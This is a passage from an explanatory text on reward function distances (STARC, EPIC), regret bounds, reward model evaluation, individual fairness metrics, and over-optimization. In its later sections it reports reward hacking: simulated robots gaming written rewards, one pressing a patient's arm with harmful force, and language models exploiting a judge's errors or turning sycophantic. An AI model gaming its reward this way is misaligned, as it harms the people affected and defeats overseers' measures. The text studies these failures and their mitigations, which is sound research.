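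Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric d has the following property. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the reward lost, as measured by R₁, when a system that follows R₂ switches from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the difference between the highest and lowest scores any policy can get under R₁. U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen metric but not on the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For some switch that is acceptable under R₂, the loss under R₁ is at least the same product with another constant in place of U, so a large distance always means a large loss is possible.

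A single choice among n options shows how the bound works. To find the distance between two lists of scores, we subtract each list's average from its scores, divide each resulting list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), and take half the straight-line distance between the two.

In this case U can be √(2n). Let u₁ and u₂ be the standardised lists and L the length of the first list before division. Switching from x to y loses L × [u₁(x) − u₁(y)]. Since y scores at least as high as x in the second list, subtracting u₂(x) − u₂(y) inside the bracket can't make it smaller. The bracket is therefore at most √2 times the length of u₁ − u₂. That length is 2d, so the bracket is at most 2√2 × d. L is at most √n/2 times the range of the original scores, so the loss is at most √(2n) × d times the range.

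Suppose an ethical standard and two drivers, Ines and Karl, score three driving speeds.

| | Slow | Normal | Fast | Pairs reversed | STARC distance | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical standard | 10 | 9 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Ines | 180 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 0.14 | 3.4 |
| Karl | 200 | 100 | 180 | 1 | 0.79 | 19.3 |

After standardising, the ethical scores are 0.47, 0.34 and −0.81, and Ines's are 0.27, 0.53 and −0.80. Half the straight-line distance between them is 0.14, so the bound is √6 × 10 × 0.14, or about 3.4 points. The fast speed would lose 10 points, so even someone who doesn't know Ines's favourite can conclude that it isn't the fast speed. She chooses the normal speed, which loses 1 point.

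Karl's bound is useless because it is at least 10 points, the most anyone can lose. He chooses the slow speed and loses nothing, but if that speed were unavailable, he would drive fast and lose 9 points. Kendall's count of reversals is the same for both drivers, while STARC reflects how much is at stake in each reversal.

Because of the bound, a threshold also corresponds to a maximum loss, which the thresholds for CP-nets did not. With three options, a threshold of 0.04 ensures that nobody loses more than about 10% of the range.

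The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. Suppose there are a million options, half of them harmless and half equally disastrous. A person's scores match the ethical ones, except that one disastrous option scores slightly above all the harmless ones. The distance is only about 0.001, but the person's top choice is disastrous. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10%, the distance threshold would have to be about 0.00007.

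### Why EPIC lacks this guarantee

EPIC's bound contains ‖R‖ where the STARC bound contains the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that ‖R‖ can be very large even when this gap is tiny, because EPIC doesn't remove redistribution.

Two reward functions can have an EPIC distance close to zero even when the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Suppose both give the same huge rewards to impossible transitions, such as a car jumping from one city to another, but give small rewards of opposite sign to everything a car can do. The huge rewards dominate the correlation, so the distance is close to zero. EPIC's bound still holds, but ‖R‖ is so large that the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss. The EPIC distance can also be above zero for two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

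Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions because something that can't happen in the training environment may become possible once people use the system elsewhere. EPIC doesn't depend on how one particular environment works, but a STARC guarantee covers only the environment it was calculated for. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how well the designers know where the system will operate.

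### Do the distances predict behaviour?

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. Another STARC metric, which added up absolute differences instead of squared ones, reached 0.873.

Larger environments require estimating the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulation of a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale that goes up to 2. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward function with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite. These estimates are in the right order, which is enough for choosing the closest of several reward functions.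 But a system that rejected any reward function with an estimated distance above 0.5 would have rejected the shaped version, even though it is equivalent to the original.

EPIC is also hard to estimate from samples, because its averages include transitions that the agent cannot make. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that can move only to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of them, and the rewards for the rest may be undefined. A learned reward function does return numbers for these transitions, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the numbers can be inaccurate because the transitions lie outside the function's training data.

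Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that calculating STARC's function V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to handle sparse samples. They report that it identified which reward functions came from the same agent better than earlier distances did.

Recent results on whether EPIC predicts successful training are mixed. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning brought reward models that judge images closer to the true reward, as measured by EPIC, and robots trained with them learned faster. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them over five rounds. On one set of ten tasks, their functions had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the environment's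 own reward function, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. But among these language-model-written functions, distance was almost unrelated to how well the trained robots scored, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on this set and +0.08 on another.

This doesn't contradict the regret bounds, which limit the worst case for optimal policies. The robots' training was imperfect, and a reward function further from the original may be easier to learn from. The researchers also measured distance only on transitions from competent policies, which reveals little about how a reward function scores strange behaviour. EPIC seems useful for separating sensible reward functions from random ones, but on this evidence it can't be used to choose among the sensible ones.

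### Reward models for language models

Researchers usually test a language model's reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the same order as a trusted source. Without ties, accuracy is 1 minus a Kendall distance on a sample of pairs, so a few errors about very bad answers hardly affect it.

Reward models' accuracy only weakly predicts how well language models perform after training. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between the two was between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks. A score that also considered the reward models' reasons reached a correlation of 0.947 on one of these benchmarks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights errors by how much they harm training, since some are harmless or even helpful. This usually improved the correlation, though it was sometimes still weak.

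How a reward model is used also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted results when a system generates several answers and picks the highest-scoring one. When the reward model was used to train a language model, results also depended on whether the two models came from the same family. One plausible explanation is that picking among ordinary answers keeps a system close to the answers in the benchmark, while training can take it far from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from those the language model currently produces.

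Regret bounds for language models take this movement into account. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a language model trained on a reward r when the true human reward is h. They proved that

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage × Var(h − r),

where regret includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The variance is a squared distance between the two rewards that ignores constant shifts, measured over the kind of answers that people have labelled. Coverage is the largest factor by which any model between the trained one and the ideal one produces some answer more often than it appears among the labelled kind. It plays the same role as K in EPIC's bound.

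In a related result, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the distance between two reward models on the original model's answers limits how much the true reward can differ after training. The constant in that bound is finite for answers of limited length, but it can still be too large for the bound to be useful.

### Individual fairness: similar people, similar decisions

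Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a distance should limit decisions directly. Their condition, individual fairness, is

D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where x and y are two people's cases, f(x) gives the probabilities of the possible decisions about x, D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the cases are for the purpose at hand. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

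Here d compares people's circumstances, such as income and debts, not their preferences. The condition also guarantees only consistency, so a bank that rejects everyone satisfies it.

If d were the distance between a person's preferences and an ethical ordering, this rule would have the odd effect of giving the most freedom to people with the least ethical preferences. The decision for someone at distance 0.01 would have to be almost the same as the ethical one, while someone at distance 1 could get any decision.

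The two settings also differ in which errors in d are dangerous. A threshold check becomes unsafe when d is underestimated. In individual fairness, an underestimate only forces the system to treat people more alike than necessary, while an overestimate permits unfair differences.

The condition is useless without a suitable d. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) identifies the lack of one as what had prevented the condition's use in practice. She proposes learning d from an arbiter, a person who knows enough to judge similarity and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers many relative questions, such as triplets, and a few numerical ones ("how different are A and B?"), which provide the absolute scale that relative answers alone can't.

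This saves effort. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and one of them, r, is the reference. Sorting the others by their distance from r takes roughly 10,000 relative questions. The arbiter then doesn't have to give a number for each applicant. A program can divide the sorted list into 20 bands, each 0.05 wide, by finding the 19 boundaries between them. It finds each boundary by repeatedly halving the list, which takes at most ten numerical questions. The total is at most 190 numerical questions, compared with 499,500 for all pairs.

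The triangle inequality then gives a cautious estimate for any two applicants:

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Apart from the rounding caused by the bands, this estimate is never too high, so it errs in the safe direction. It can be much too low, though. If one applicant differs from r only in income and another only in debts, they may be equally far from r, and the estimate would then be 0. Using more reference applicants and taking the largest estimate reduces this problem.

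*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) uses absolute ratings instead. The researchers collected people's judgements of how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend, and tested several metric learning algorithms on these judgements. COMPAS is a program that American courts have used for such predictions. The researchers argue that ratings are more practical because records of past judgements about individuals often exist already, while comparisons have to be collected specially.

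But ratings can carry a rater's prejudice into the metric. If raters give two equally risky defendants 4 and 7 out of 10 because of the defendants' race, a metric fitted to those ratings could put them 0.3 apart. The fairness condition would then allow a difference of 30 percentage points in their chances of release. Here the metric overestimates d, which is the dangerous kind of error.

Jung and colleagues (2019) collect people's judgements about pairs and use them as constraints when training the decision rule, instead of learning a metric. Nobody has to say how different two defendants are, which avoids the problem of scale. However, the judgements directly constrain only the pairs that people have seen, and the decision rule has to generalise to everyone else.

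### What happens when a system searches

A learned distance can be accurate for ordinary plans and still fail when a system uses it to search for acceptable ones. Suppose a system has a million possible plans, all at a true distance of 0.3 from the ethical ordering, and accepts any plan whose estimated distance is below 0.1. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, about one plan in 32,000 passes by mistake. A person who checked 100 random plans would almost certainly find no mistakes. But about 32 of the million plans pass, and the system can choose whichever of them it ranks highest.

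No study seems to have tested this for distances between preferences. The closest evidence comes from learned reward models, where a system searches for answers with high scores instead of small distances.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case in which an automated judge overrates a few rare answers. Suppose a language model gives a bad answer one time in 1,000. People and the judge both score good answers 0, but people score bad answers −1 and the judge scores them +1. The judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Training with β = 10 multiplies the odds of a bad answer by about 22,000, so about 96% of the trained model's answers are bad.

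In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the search exploited reward functions that people had written. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward. Two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural, though their ratings are weak evidence about people in general. Simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place could earn similar rewards. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with a measured force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A small distance from these reward functions would have guaranteed little, because the functions themselves were wrong.

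The amount of human data limits how much a search can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. K is the limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moves the model from its starting point. This K is unrelated to the K in EPIC's bound.

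Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise this limit, though it can still exploit the reward model's errors. More data helps, but doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-logarithmic form with up to 300,000 comparisons and reported that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A large reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so the tests show how well small models learn to imitate a large one. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that the true reward first rises with the square root of the divergence and later falls.

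A system can over-optimize a reward model's score even without changing its language model. If it generates n answers and picks the one with the highest score, that answer has an n/(n + 1) probability of scoring higher than another answer from the same language model. But according to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), regret measured by the true reward can also grow with n, because the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

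### Uncertainty, caution and fresh judgements

One reply is to estimate how uncertain the model is. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the example of two actions with almost equal estimated rewards, where the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. Choosing the other action is more sensible, but a system that only maximises estimated reward chooses the less certain one.

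A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and see where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their outputs: take the average, take the worst case, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. For distances, the worst case is the largest estimate, and the penalty has to be added instead of subtracted. If three models estimate a plan's distance as 0.04, 0.05 and 0.15, the average of 0.08 is below a threshold of 0.1, but the worst case is above it.

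This catches only errors on which the models differ. If all three learned from people who never considered animals, they may all rate a plan that harms animals as close to the ethical ordering.

A stricter threshold leaves room for error. In the example with a million plans, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the expected number of wrongly accepted plans from 32 to 0.3. But the system also rejects more good plans. A plan whose true distance is 0.08 passes the old threshold 66% of the time and the new one 27% of the time. Searching more plans also requires a larger margin. With a billion plans, about 290 would wrongly pass even the stricter threshold. These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve, but large errors in a learned distance may be much more common than a bell curve predicts.

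Limiting the search is another form of caution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the scoring error has a known limit at each distance from the system's original behaviour, restricting how far the system can move also limits how much it can exploit the error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training the system on a pessimistic estimate of its true improvement. The estimate falls as the behaviour moves away from a reference policy, and falls faster if the learned reward correlates only weakly with the true one. Both methods require designers to know how large the errors can be, which they rarely do.

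New human judgements can correct errors in the reward model. The usual method is to train the system, ask people to judge its new answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the decline in true quality, but that each round helps less than the one before. Every round also needs new labels and another training run.

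Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask which answers people should label before the final training begins. Labelling the original model's typical answers works badly, because the judge overrates few of them. Their method, envelope sampling, draws answers from a model already trained against the current judge and gives extra weight to that model's rarer answers. People therefore see the judge's mistakes that training would exploit.

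In the simple case above, suppose there are 100 different bad answers and each label corrects the judge only for the answer it labels. The formulas of Dandapanthula and colleagues give a 95% probability that at least 73% of the trained model's answers would still be bad even after 71,000 labels on typical answers. With about 1,540 labels from envelope sampling, there is the same probability that bad answers would be rarer than one in ten million. A real judge would generalise from one bad answer to similar ones, so both methods should need fewer labels in practice.

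Dandapanthula and colleagues found that envelope sampling reduced the exploitation of the judge's errors in their experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), while labelling typical answers didn't. Their theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to human opinion, which they admit usually can't be verified.

The same approach could work for a learned distance. Before a system acts on the distance, its designers could run the system's search for plans in a simulation and then ask people to judge the plans it finds, including some it would rarely choose. If people judge a plan to be far from the ethical ordering but the system scored it as close, the designers can use that judgement to correct an error in the distance that the search would otherwise exploit.
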